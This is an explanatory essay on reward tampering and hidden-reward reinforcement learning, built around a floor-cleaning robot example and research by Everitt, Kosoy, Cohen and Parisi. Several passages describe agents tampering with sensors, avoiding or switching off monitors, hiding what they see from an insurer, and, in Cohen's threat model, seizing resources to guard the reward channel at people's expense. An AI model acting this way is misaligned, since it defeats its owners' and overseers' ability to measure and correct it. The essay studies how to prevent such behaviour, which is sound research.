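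An agent with a latent reward may also have a good reason not to look. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent is making paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see how the metal is taking shape, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the work. The agent should check now and then while it is learning to use the controls, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. Likewise, if looking used battery power worth 0.7 points to the floor robot, looking would be worth −1.1 in total, and mopping without looking would be better at −1. Neither agent is avoiding bad news, since both would look if looking didn't ruin the work or use up power.

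### The causal version

The argument can also be drawn as a diagram, which makes it easier to apply when there are no numbers. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and everything else that matters. Arrows between the nodes represent causal influence, or information the agent has when it decides.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. For the display-maximising robot there is a short chain of this kind:

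covering the camera → picture → displayed score.

For the robot with a latent reward, the only chain through the picture is longer:

covering the camera → picture → decision to mop → floor → latent reward.

The longer chain passes through the robot's later decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, if every chain from an observation to the reward passes through at least one of the agent's actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else. The robot might wipe the lens or turn on a light, but it has no reason to cover the camera.

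The display-maximising robot also uses its camera to decide when to mop, so its diagram contains a longer chain as well as the short one. Because of the longer chain, an ordinary reward-maximiser's need for information can partly discourage it from tampering. Giving the robot a latent reward removes the short chain and leaves only the longer one, which discourages tampering.

Everitt and colleagues note that a missing chain rules out a reason to tamper, but the presence of a chain shows only that there may be a reason. For example, the display-maximising robot's diagram would look the same if covering the camera made the display show −10, but the robot would then leave the camera alone. An agent can also follow the rule and still seek information in ways that nobody wants. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's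 preferences.

### Who has made the argument

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares the formulas that two agents use to value an action *a*. A reinforcement-learning agent uses Σ P(*s* | *a*) P(*r* | *s*) *r*, where *r* is the reward signal it will receive. A "utility agent" uses Σ P(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*), where *u* assigns a value to the state itself. The paper credits Hibbard with showing that the utility agent does not wirehead, and adds that this is easy to believe because the reward signal does not appear in that agent's formula. In the chess example, the utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent tries to make its sensors report a win.

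The same paper compares the two agents to people considering Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them the most pleasant delusions possible but make them useless to the real world. Only the reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine. The formulas cover an agent that acts only once, so they capture the first three steps of the argument. Good's theorem is needed when the agent will act again and could use what it sees.

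In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. They write that the robot should not see avoiding monitoring or deliberately damaging the sensors as an effective way to avoid negative feedback. In their model, a spill counts against the robot even when the owner is out and the monitor shows no penalty.

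They also consider a more conventional model, in which the penalty arrives only when the owner comes home and finds the wet floor. This works less well because the water may dry before the owner returns, or the robot may learn to spill water only where the owner won't notice, and in both cases the penalty never arrives. Separating the monitor from the task solves this problem, but only by definition. Parisi and colleagues build step 2 into their model, and the robot still has to learn how bad a spill is from the times when somebody is watching. Their monitor can also have rewards of its own, such as a penalty for each use. If that penalty is large, a robot may still avoid the monitor for the same reason that the floor robot may avoid looking when doing so greatly reduces its reward.

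### Seeing the reward as evidence

The argument doesn't require designers to hide the display. If the robot with a latent reward can see its display and treats the number as information about the floor, Good's theorem implies that this can't lower its expected reward, and it may well help. A robot with a poor view of the floor could learn from a score of −10 that it had missed a puddle. Hiding the score would remove that information without making the robot less inclined to tamper, because its goal already gives it no incentive to do so.

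The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) argued in conference slides that the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is wrong to treat reward signals as actual rewards. A reward signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward, so "hijacking the mechanism loses information".

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, extends the idea to people and animals. He compares reward signals in the brain to signals from the retina, which help us judge how far away an object is. That judgement is about the object, not the signal. He argues that a reward signal is likewise evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is trying to increase. A rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because that would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about that quantity. He likens an artificial reward signal to an optical illusion, which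 we can discount once we know its source.

The floor robot shows why that last condition is important. Suppose it rests all day and reads its display in the evening. If the camera was clear, −10 means that the floor was wet and 0 means that it was dry. If the camera was covered, the display shows 0 either way. A robot that takes the cover into account learns nothing from the 0 and still estimates its reward at −4, but one that takes every 0 at face value concludes that the floor was dry and raises its estimate to 0. The second robot can predict this in the morning, so its expected later estimate no longer equals its present one. Covering the camera now seems to be worth 0, against −0.4 for looking, so the robot again has an incentive to tamper.

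*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a general proof of this. Its agent is unsure which utility function is the true one and learns about it from the reward signal. If the agent takes every signal at face value, its estimate of the true utility always equals the signal. Maximising the estimate is then the same as maximising the signal, so the agent has as much reason to wirehead as any other reward-maximiser. To avoid this, the paper requires the agent's expected belief after seeing the signal to equal its belief beforehand. In the paper's example, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change my belief about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes, and believes the picture, violates the condition.

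*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proves a related result about agents that learn their reward function as they act. Such an agent might steer its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, but it cannot do so if the learning process consists of learning facts about the environment. Conservation explains why, since an agent can't expect to shift its average estimate of a fixed fact. If the robot is trying to learn how much its owner really minds a wet floor, it gains nothing by asking only when the owner is in a good mood. But if its goal is defined as whatever the owner says when asked, the owner's mood affects the goal itself, so the robot has a reason to wait for a good mood before asking.

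## What the argument assumes

The argument stipulates that the floor robot's new goal is the one its designers intended, which is to care about the floor. In practice, designers might give it a goal that only resembles the one they meant, or the robot might misread the goal. It might come to value its own estimate of how things are going. Even a robot with the right goal may have good reasons not to check the floor, if checking takes time or energy or if somebody reacts to what it sees.

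### A hidden score is still a score

Suppose the designers remove the robot's display. A logger now reads the camera and stores a score each evening in a file the robot never sees. The scoring program is unchanged, so a covered camera still produces a 0. The robot knows how all this works and tries to make the stored number as large as possible.

The expected entry in the file is −0.4 if the robot looks and mops wet floors, and 0 if it covers the camera. So it covers the camera, as it did when it had a display, and again has no reason to mop. Hiding the score made no difference because the robot could gain from raising it without seeing it.

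In a causal diagram, hiding the score deletes the arrow from the score to the robot's later decisions. The path from the camera through the picture to the score remains, so the diagram still doesn't meet Everitt and colleagues' condition for ruling out tampering.

Hiding the score can still make tampering harder to discover. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that is rewarded for keeping a computer system fast and secure. While examining a suspicious process, it notices that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It finds that changing the variable would raise its reward enormously, then starts encrypting the whole system so that nothing can lower the number again. If the program had never seen its reward, it would have had nothing to compare the variable with. Likewise, a floor robot that knew nothing about the logger could not learn by trial and error that a covered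 camera scores 0. But this protection lasts only while the agent doesn't know how it is scored, and a robot that could read the logger's code could work out the effect of covering the camera without trying it.

The designers could also give the logger its own camera. Covering the robot's camera would then not improve the score, but covering the logger's camera would guarantee a 0. The result would depend on whether the robot can reach the logger's camera, and hiding the score does not affect that.

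So the reward has to depend on the floor itself, not on any record the robot can alter. Michael Cohen, the first author of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, doubts that designers can arrange this for an agent acting in the real world. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he points out that such an agent learns about the world only through its actions and observations. To write the rule, the designers would need to know what every possible sequence of actions and observations implies about the world, and program that in. He concludes that the remedy Everitt and colleagues propose for input tampering works only in an environment the agent already knows.

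The objection is stronger for some goals than for others. Nobody can write down a rule for how well the world is going, but the amount of water on a floor is at least a definite physical quantity. Even so, the floor robot needs a model that connects pictures to water, and somebody has to supply that model or let the robot learn it.

### What past rewards leave open

Designers who can't write the rule usually send the agent rewards and rely on it to work out what they are for. A year of honest scores would fit two hypotheses equally well, one that the robot's score depends on the floor and the other that it depends on the picture the logger receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this, test the two hypotheses and end up acting on the second.

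In the box-and-camera example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box "distal", and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees "proximal". Other hypotheses lie between and beyond these two, such as that reward is the number that travels down a particular wire.

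The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other cheaply.
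5. If we can't think of a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test with the piece of paper and then drops the distal hypothesis. The last two lead from there to catastrophe. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, explains that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and that people would lose the competition for energy. An agent can have a reason to tamper without being able to win that competition, so the first four assumptions are the important ones here.

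An example shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true, and testing that hypothesis means giving up the honest reward for one step. An agent that gives the hypothesis probability *p* and has *n* steps left gains 0.1 × *p* × *n* on average from the test and loses 0.9. The test is therefore worthwhile if *n* is greater than 9/*p*, which is 900 steps if *p* is 1 per cent and nine billion if *p* is one in a billion.

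An agent that plans only a few steps ahead therefore has little reason to run the test, and Cohen accepts in the essay that short planning horizons are one way to avoid the problem. But many people will want agents that plan over the long term.

A strong enough bias would also prevent the test. Cohen agrees that the argument probably fails for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. "Winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves the planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so 30 extra bits reduce the odds to about one in a billion. But an agent that works among cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits.

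Designers might try to create the bias through training. One of the podcast's hosts suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis still fits with a small amendment, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. Each amendment makes the hypothesis more complex, so after enough of them the agent might ignore the hypothesis. He would like people to investigate whether this is feasible.

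Cohen's estimates suggest that he finds the assumptions about rational planning, bias and the small downside of testing the least secure. The estimates are deliberately optimistic and cover very advanced agents whose developers make no attempt to avoid his argument. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the planning assumption fails for at least 40 per cent of these agents, a 25 per cent chance that the bias assumption fails for at least 35 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that the testing assumption fails for at least 30 per cent.

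Designers could instead try to put tampering out of reach. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an agent that, under a formal assumption they examine empirically, eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. Cohen's essay describes the physical arrangement, which seals the agent in with a human operator and ends the episode if anything threatens the seal. This removes the incentive to change the outside world, but the operator is inside with the agent. Cohen calls the arrangement "a bit of an ordeal" to set up and doubts that many developers would do so unless legally required.

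### Objections to the experiment

Some researchers reject the argument because they doubt that advanced agents will try to maximise reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form ideas about what brings reward in each game, test them and act on the results. He thinks an agent that had learned this strategy would also use it elsewhere.

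The example does show that a capable agent needs to model where reward comes from. But a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and still not want to take it. Cohen attributes this to innate drives, arguing that many human goals don't come from reward, so people have no reason to pursue it at all costs. If he is right, the argument also wouldn't apply to an agent with built-in goals, though somebody would have to know how to build them in. Whether training by reward produces agents that plan for reward is a separate question.

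I find another objection more serious, and it concerns what the experiment can show.

The paper test refutes the claim that the signal always equals the number on the box. It can't refute the claim that the number is what matters and the signal only reports it, because on that view the agent has just faked a report. An agent that treats reward as evidence, like the one Russell and de Font-Reaulx describe, would learn from the test only that its camera can be fooled. The argument therefore assumes that the agent's goal is to receive reward, so that its hypotheses are about what brings reward.

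Cohen's essay argues that changing the type of evidence doesn't solve the problem. Whether designers supply rewards, demonstrations or comparisons between actions, the agent has to consider many hypotheses about what the evidence means, including that its goal is to control the physical process that produces the evidence. This seems right, but if the agent treats the signal as a report, no experiment with paper can confirm that hypothesis. In that case, how much weight the agent gives it depends largely on the assumptions about evidence its designers built in.

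### What changes if the agent stops seeing its reward

In an appendix to the essay, Cohen considers an agent that has seen rewards in the past and knows it no longer sees them. It tries to maximise the reward it would get if the rewards were still arriving. It has no reason to run the paper test, because the two hypotheses now predict the same observations. It remains uncertain which is true, so it should rationally maximise the average of the two possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

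The floor robot shows what this involves. Let *w* be the probability it gives to the hypothesis that the floor is what counts.

| Plan | Reward if the floor counts | Reward if the stored number counts | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, and mop if wet | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Cover the camera and mop | −1 | 0 | −*w* |
| Cover the camera and rest | −4 | 0 | −4*w* |

The robot looks if *w* is above 0.4. Below that it covers the camera, but it still mops as long as *w* is above zero, so its owner never loses more than 1 point a day on average. If the robot could see its score and run the test, *w* might fall to zero, and it would have no reason to mop. Here hiding the reward does help, because it preserves the robot's doubt about its goal.

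The robot may still tamper while doing its job. If the logger has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and keep its own view of the floor. This plan earns −0.4 if the floor counts and 0 if the stored number counts, which is at least as good as any other plan for every value of *w*.

Cohen expects the same of the agent with the magic box. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to guarding it and to raising the number on the box. Neither aim would outweigh the other, because both rewards lie between 0 and 1. But this is reassuring only if the agent can pursue both aims at once. An agent can put a cloth over a camera and still take care of the floor, but building a fortress around a camera might use resources that people need.

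An agent that has never seen a reward has no past rewards to interpret, so its designers have to convey the goal in some other way. The agent may be just as unsure what that other evidence means. Cohen also notes that cutting off the rewards makes the agent less able to refine its understanding of its goal.

### When the estimate becomes the goal

An agent that can't see its reward can still infer it. The inference is harmless if the agent uses its present beliefs to maximise the expected value of its estimate, because that value equals the expected latent reward. The equality holds only for averages, so it doesn't cover an agent that cares about some other feature of its estimate.

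Suppose the designers give the robot 1 point each evening if it believes the floor is probably dry, and deduct 1 point if it mops. In the morning, it is 60 per cent confident that the floor is dry. If it rests without looking, it will still be 60 per cent confident in the evening and is certain to earn the point. If it looks, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding a wet floor, in which case it nets zero whether it leaves the floor wet or mops it. Looking therefore earns 0.6 points on average, compared with 1 point for resting, so the robot doesn't look.

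The robot's beliefs are accurate throughout, and its average confidence is the same whether it looks or not. But it gains by keeping its confidence on one side of a threshold, and looking could move it to the other side. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* rules out such goals by requiring the reward to be affine, meaning that the value of a mixture of two states is the weighted average of their values. A 40 per cent chance of a wet floor then counts four-tenths as much as a certainly wet floor, and the robot gains nothing by remaining unsure.

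The robot might also deceive its later self if it ranks plans by the estimate of the day's reward it will hold in the evening. It could stick a photograph of a dry floor over its lens, delete its memory of doing so, and rest. In the evening it would see a dry floor and estimate the day's reward at 0, which is better than the −0.4 it expects from looking. If it instead ranked plans by its morning beliefs, it would value this one at −4. The trick also works only if the later self trusts what it sees, and a robot that knew it might do this would be suspicious of a gap in its memory.

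### When looking has a price

Good's theorem covers only free information, and the earlier battery example showed that looking can be a mistake if it uses enough power. A smaller drain on the battery changes the robot's decision only on some days. Suppose each look uses 0.3 points' worth of power. If the floor is wet with probability *p*, a perfect look is worth 9*p* points when *p* is below 0.1, because the robot would otherwise rest, and 1 − *p* points when *p* is higher, because it would otherwise mop. The robot therefore looks only when *p* is between about 3 and 70 per cent. On a day when the floor is 80 per cent likely to be wet, it mops without looking.

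Other people may also penalize the robot for what it sees. Suppose an insurer reads the robot's log and deducts 2 points whenever the log shows that the robot saw a puddle. If the robot looks, it now loses 3 points on each wet day, including 1 for mopping, and averages −1.2. Mopping without looking scores −1, so the robot covers its camera. If it could switch off the log, looking would average −0.4 again, so it has an even stronger incentive to hide what it sees from the insurer. People face similar choices. A hostage, for instance, may be safer not having seen the kidnapper's face.

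Good's theorem also assumes that the agent will interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose the camera misses half of all wet floors and never shows a puddle on a dry one, and the robot knows that it will believe whatever picture it gets. The assumption then fails, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the robot leaves the camera clear, it will mop on 20 per cent of days and leave a wet floor unmopped on another 20 per cent, for an average of −2.2. If it covers the camera, it will mop every day, for −1. The robot should therefore cover the camera to prevent its own later mistake.

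A future self may also have different aims. A smoker who overestimates the dangers of smoking may prefer not to learn the true risk, because knowing it would weaken their future resolve to quit. Artificial agents whose reward function can change over time may face the same conflict.

### When looking is itself evidence

A more controversial exception arises when the decision to look is evidence about what the agent will find. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

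Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed box, for an expected $990,000. If you looked inside first, you would know what it contained and would take both boxes, since the second adds $1,000 either way. The predictor would probably have foreseen this, so your expected winnings would be $11,000. According to this theory, you should therefore turn down a free look. Causal decision theory, which is based only on the effects of your choice, recommends taking both boxes whether you look or not, so under it you have no reason to avoid looking.

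Ahmed and Salow argue that looking first is rational only as a way to make your action depend on the answer to a question. The floor robot meets this condition because it looks in order to mop wet floors and leave dry ones alone.

### Why people avoid bad news

People sometimes avoid information that is free and private. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease, choose not to take the genetic test. Some have practical reasons, such as worries about insurance, but others don't want to live with a bad result.

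Dread can make it rational to decline a genetic test. Suppose a person with probability *p* of having the gene suffers 10*p*² units of dread. At *p* = 0.5, an untested person suffers 2.5 units. The test raises dread to 10 units or lowers it to zero with equal probability, for an average of 5. The person should take the test only if acting on the result is worth more than the extra 2.5 units of dread.

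If dread were proportional to *p*, the good and bad news would cancel out and the test would add no dread on average. The person avoids the test because dread grows faster than the probability of illness, much as the robot with a bonus for confidence avoided looking because its reward jumped at 50 per cent. Never looking may be a good policy for the person, because the dread is a real harm, whereas the robot's bonus is only a design mistake and its owner still has a wet floor four days in ten.

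## Learning from rewards that are rarely or never seen

The floor robot knew its reward function from the start, but most agents have to learn theirs from experience. An agent that doesn't see its rewards has less to learn from, so it usually learns more slowly and sometimes can't learn at all.

### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a small example of the worst case. In essence, an agent has two buttons, and each press puts the world in a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0. Under one hypothesis, the left button always leads to the good state and the right button to the bad one, and under the other, the reverse. The agent knows what both states are worth, but it receives the same blank observation whatever happens.

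The two hypotheses predict the same observations forever but have opposite best actions. If the agent gives each a probability of one half, it expects 0.5 per press whichever button it chooses, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1. Theorists call this shortfall *regret*. A problem is learnable if an agent can bring its average regret per step towards zero as its horizon grows, but here the average stays close to 0.5. The agent never finds out which button is better, even though no press does lasting damage.

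The problem doesn't show up in the agent's perceived reward. That reward is 0.5 after every press, and no policy can raise it, so the agent is optimal by that measure. Replacing actual reward with perceived reward preserves expected totals but not regret, because the informed agent used for comparison is also credited with only 0.5 per press.

Kosoy compares this to a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing anyone could observe. Her remedy is to attach rewards only to things that do affect what could be observed. She defines a state by what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions, so states that no experiment could tell apart count as one state with one reward. She proves that if the affine condition described earlier also holds, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The agent follows a procedure that is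 certain to end, then uses its observations to calculate a number that on average equals the reward in the state where the experiment began.

The estimate from a single run can be far off, since her construction produces estimates from −2 to 2 for rewards between 0 and 1. The experiment can also spoil what it measures, as opening the shutter spoiled the paperclips.

In an easier example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it sees the whole state without knowing its reward. It can learn which metal is heavier by testing the balls.

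For problems of this kind, where the agent sees the state but has to learn how the world works, Kosoy proves a bound on regret per step:

regret ≤ *C* × ∛[*K* (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

as γ approaches 1. *C* is a fixed constant. *K* grows with the length of the experiment, with how much a bad starting position can cost, and with the complexity of the possible reward functions. When the agent sees its reward, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Leaving out the logarithm, a tenfold cut in the bound takes a horizon 1,000 times as long if the reward is hidden, and 100 times as long if it is visible.

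The difference comes from having to stop work to measure the reward. Kosoy's algorithm picks a hypothesis at random using its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, then runs the reward experiment and picks again. A rough calculation shows where a cube root could come from. If the agent runs *n* one-step experiments in *H* steps, it loses a fraction *n*/*H* of its working time, and its error shrinks like 1/√*n*. The two losses are equal when *n* = *H*^(2/3). With a million steps, the agent would run 10,000 experiments, losing 1 per cent of its time and leaving an error of about 1 per cent. If it could see the reward at every step without stopping work, the error would be about 0.1 per cent. Kosoy's result is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap.

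The bound also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it does not cover cases where the agent dies. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stopping bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, her definition gives its death one fixed reward, whether or not the person survives. The robot therefore cannot prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. She suggests adding a human adviser who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable, but leaves the proof for later work.

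### Paying to see a reward

The simplest costly experiment is paying a fee to see the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that always collects its reward but sees it only when it pays a query cost *c*. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, connect the fee to the human labour of constructing rewards.

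Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. An agent that never checks its rewards should always pull the first lever. If it instead pulls the second lever once and gives up 2 points to see the result, it expects 0.4 from that pull, before subtracting the 2 points, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 from each later one. Checking raises its expected total if it has at least 12 pulls, including the first.

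One query is enough here because the payoffs never vary. When payoffs vary, the value of a query depends on how many more queries the agent will make and what those might show. Krueger and colleagues report that computing this value is intractable even when the agent only chooses among levers, so they rely on heuristics. In problems with many states, distant rewards matter too. In one of Schulze and Evans's test problems, every reward affects the value of the agent's first choice, so the agent should query everywhere.

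The usual way to explore also fails. Many algorithms optimistically assume that an untried action is excellent, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward disappoints. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) puts such an agent in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. It assumes both coins are excellent, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it then sees no reward, it doesn't correct its estimate, and it makes the same choice next time.

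Their remedy separates exploring from collecting reward. At step *t*, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If (log *t*)/*N* is above a threshold, where *N* is the number of times it has tried that combination, it goes to that state and takes that action, whatever reward it expects. Otherwise it takes the best action it knows. Because log *t* grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

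### Monitored decision processes

In active reinforcement learning, an agent that accepts the penalty for asking always sees the true reward. Real feedback is less dependable, since an owner may be out or a sensor may have a flat battery. The monitored Markov decision process of Parisi and colleagues covers these cases by joining two processes, an environment and a monitor. Each has its own states, actions, transitions and reward. The environment's reward is *r*ᵉ, and the monitor's is *r*ᵐ, which might be a penalty for using the monitor. The agent sees the states of both and chooses an action for each.

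The environment's reward does not go straight to the agent. A monitor function *M* passes on a *proxy reward*,

*r̂*ᵉ ~ *M*(*r*ᵉ, *s*ᵐ, *a*ᵐ),

where *s*ᵐ and *a*ᵐ are the monitor's state and the agent's monitor action. The proxy is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward shown". The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of *r*ᵉ + *r*ᵐ, although it sees only *r̂*ᵉ and *r*ᵐ. What happens in the environment can affect the monitor, as when a robot walks out of a sensor's range, but the monitor cannot affect *r*ᵉ.

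A learning algorithm needs a rule for handling ⊥, which is not a number. Parisi and colleagues show the danger of counting it as 0 with an example that has three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A loses 10 points, and coming back gains 2. A round trip between B and C gains 1 and loses 1. Monitoring is free and optional. An agent that counts ⊥ as 0 can leave the trip to A unmonitored and ask for monitoring on the way back. It then estimates that it earns 2 points per round trip, when it actually loses 8.

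### Five ways to treat a missing reward

Parisi and colleagues tested five rules for handling ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner, earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and loses 0.2 points for each monitored step. In the Simple grid, the agent can ask for monitoring at any time. The Penalty grid adds cells where the agent loses 10 points. The Button grid keeps those cells, but the agent has to bump into a button to turn the monitor on or off. In all three, the best policy is to reach the goal safely with as little monitoring as possible.

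All five rules are versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, ·), so it needs a value for *r*. With each rule, all 100 training runs on a grid settled on the same policy within 10,000 steps.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
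| Count it as 0 | Pays to see the goal reward | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored | Crosses penalty cells, turns the monitor on, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Always pays for monitoring | Always pays for monitoring | Moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Keep two *Q* tables and add them | Optimal | Optimal | Gets stuck against a wall in the starting corner when the monitor is on |
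| Keep two *Q* tables and put the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Leaves the monitor on |
| Learn a model of the reward | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

If an agent counts ⊥ as 0, it again avoids bad news. Suppose the shortest route to the goal crosses one penalty cell. The agent crosses that cell unmonitored, counts the penalty as 0, and gives up 0.2 in reward to observe the 1 at the goal. Ignoring discounting, it values the route at 0.8, when the true value is −9.2. It would also value a longer, safe route at 0.8, so discounting makes it prefer the route through the penalty cell. Both the penalty and the goal reward count towards its true return whether or not it observes them.

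The task's objective correctly includes every penalty, even those the agent doesn't observe. The fault lies in the learning rule, which assigned a number to each unobserved reward, so the agent in effect maximised a visible reward. Designers can therefore specify a latent reward correctly and still get an agent that avoids bad news.

Other constants don't work either. When Parisi and colleagues counted ⊥ as −10, the agent chose to be monitored all the time, even though monitoring reduced its reward. When they counted it as 1, the agent avoided both the monitor and the goal, because it seemed to earn a point for each step it wandered unmonitored. In the Button grid, it used the button to turn the monitor off and then ignored the penalty cells.

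If the agent skips the update when it can't see the reward, its starting estimates for unmonitored actions never change. If those estimates are low, it always asks for monitoring. When the experimenters set them high, the agent never asked for monitoring and moved at random.

The two-table rules learn one table from the environment's rewards and another from the monitor's. In the Button grid, with the monitor on, the environment table favours the safe way down from the starting corner. The monitor table favours going right, across the penalty cells, because the monitor's charges stop sooner that way. The sum of the two tables favours neither move, and the agent walks into the wall. Giving the environment table priority avoids this, but then the agent never makes the detour to turn the monitor off.

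Under the successful rule, the agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever it sees ⊥. The average doesn't depend on the monitor's state. Once the agent has seen a penalty cell take away 10 points, it counts −10 for that cell whether the monitor is on or off, so turning the monitor off only avoids the charge.

This works because the designers told the agent which variables belong to the monitor. If they had counted a cloth over the camera as part of the environment, the model would have a separate entry for "wet floor, camera covered". The agent would never observe a reward for that entry, so it would again have to guess what ⊥ means.

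Parisi and colleagues also measured how much the missing rewards slow learning by comparing the reward model with an "oracle" that saw every reward. In the Penalty grid, the model needed 445 steps on average to find the best policy, and the oracle needed 353. When they added a little random noise to the rewards, these figures rose to 9,793 and 5,686, because the agent had to see each reward many times. In a harder version, only one of five monitors was on at any moment. Asking that monitor carried a penalty of 0.2, while asking any of the others earned a reward of 0.001, which gave the agent a small incentive not to look. With noisy rewards, the model then needed 56,346 steps and the oracle needed 23,087, and 3 of the model's 100 runs failed to find the best policy in time.

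### Conditions for learning the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward model finds an optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and three conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any combined state of environment and monitor to any other. Every environment reward must be visible in some circumstances that keep recurring. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

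The proof relies on the agent continuing to explore. It then visits every state and sees every reward repeatedly, so its running averages approach the true average rewards. Its updates then become the same as those of ordinary Q-learning, which converges to an optimal policy under standard conditions.

If the agent can't always get back, it may be cut off before it has learned enough, for example because a monitor breaks for good on the first day or a door locks behind the robot. If the monitor misreports rewards, the averages approach the wrong numbers. In the example with places A, B and C, a monitor that only reports values from −1 to 1 turns −10 into −1 and 2 into 1, so a trip to A looks just as good as a trip to C.

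If an agent never sees some of the rewards, it may be unable to learn the best policy. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for all versions of the problem that the agent cannot tell apart. A single hidden cell on the way to a goal can make a problem unsolvable, because the agent should step on the cell if its hidden reward is +1 and go around it if the reward is −1. In a "hopeless" problem, such as one where the monitor never shows anything, the agent can't rule out any reward function.

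### Rewards that go missing because they are bad

The proof also needs the chance of seeing a reward, for a given state and action, not to depend on the reward's value, which the three conditions don't require. Otherwise the agent's averages are unreliable. Suppose an action gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the monitor hides every −1. This monitor is truthful by the definition above, since it never shows a false number. The agent keeps seeing rewards for the action, but its running average is 1, while the true average is 0. It can't distinguish this action from one that always gives +1 under a monitor that fails half the time. The nine-cell grids meet this extra requirement.

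Statisticians call data that violate the assumption missing not at random. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study this problem when using records of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip a questionnaire about their health. In online advertising, large purchases tend to go missing because customers often click on one device and buy on another. So it would be wrong to assume that missing rewards are always low.

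Their method uses what happens next. A patient who skips the questionnaire still has later laboratory results, and these carry information about the missing answer. Wei and colleagues look for a *bridge function* *b* of the state, the action and the next state *s′* whose average equals the reward:

E[*b*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | *r*, *s*, *a*] = *r*.

They fit *b* to the cases where the reward is on record, then use it to fill in the rest.

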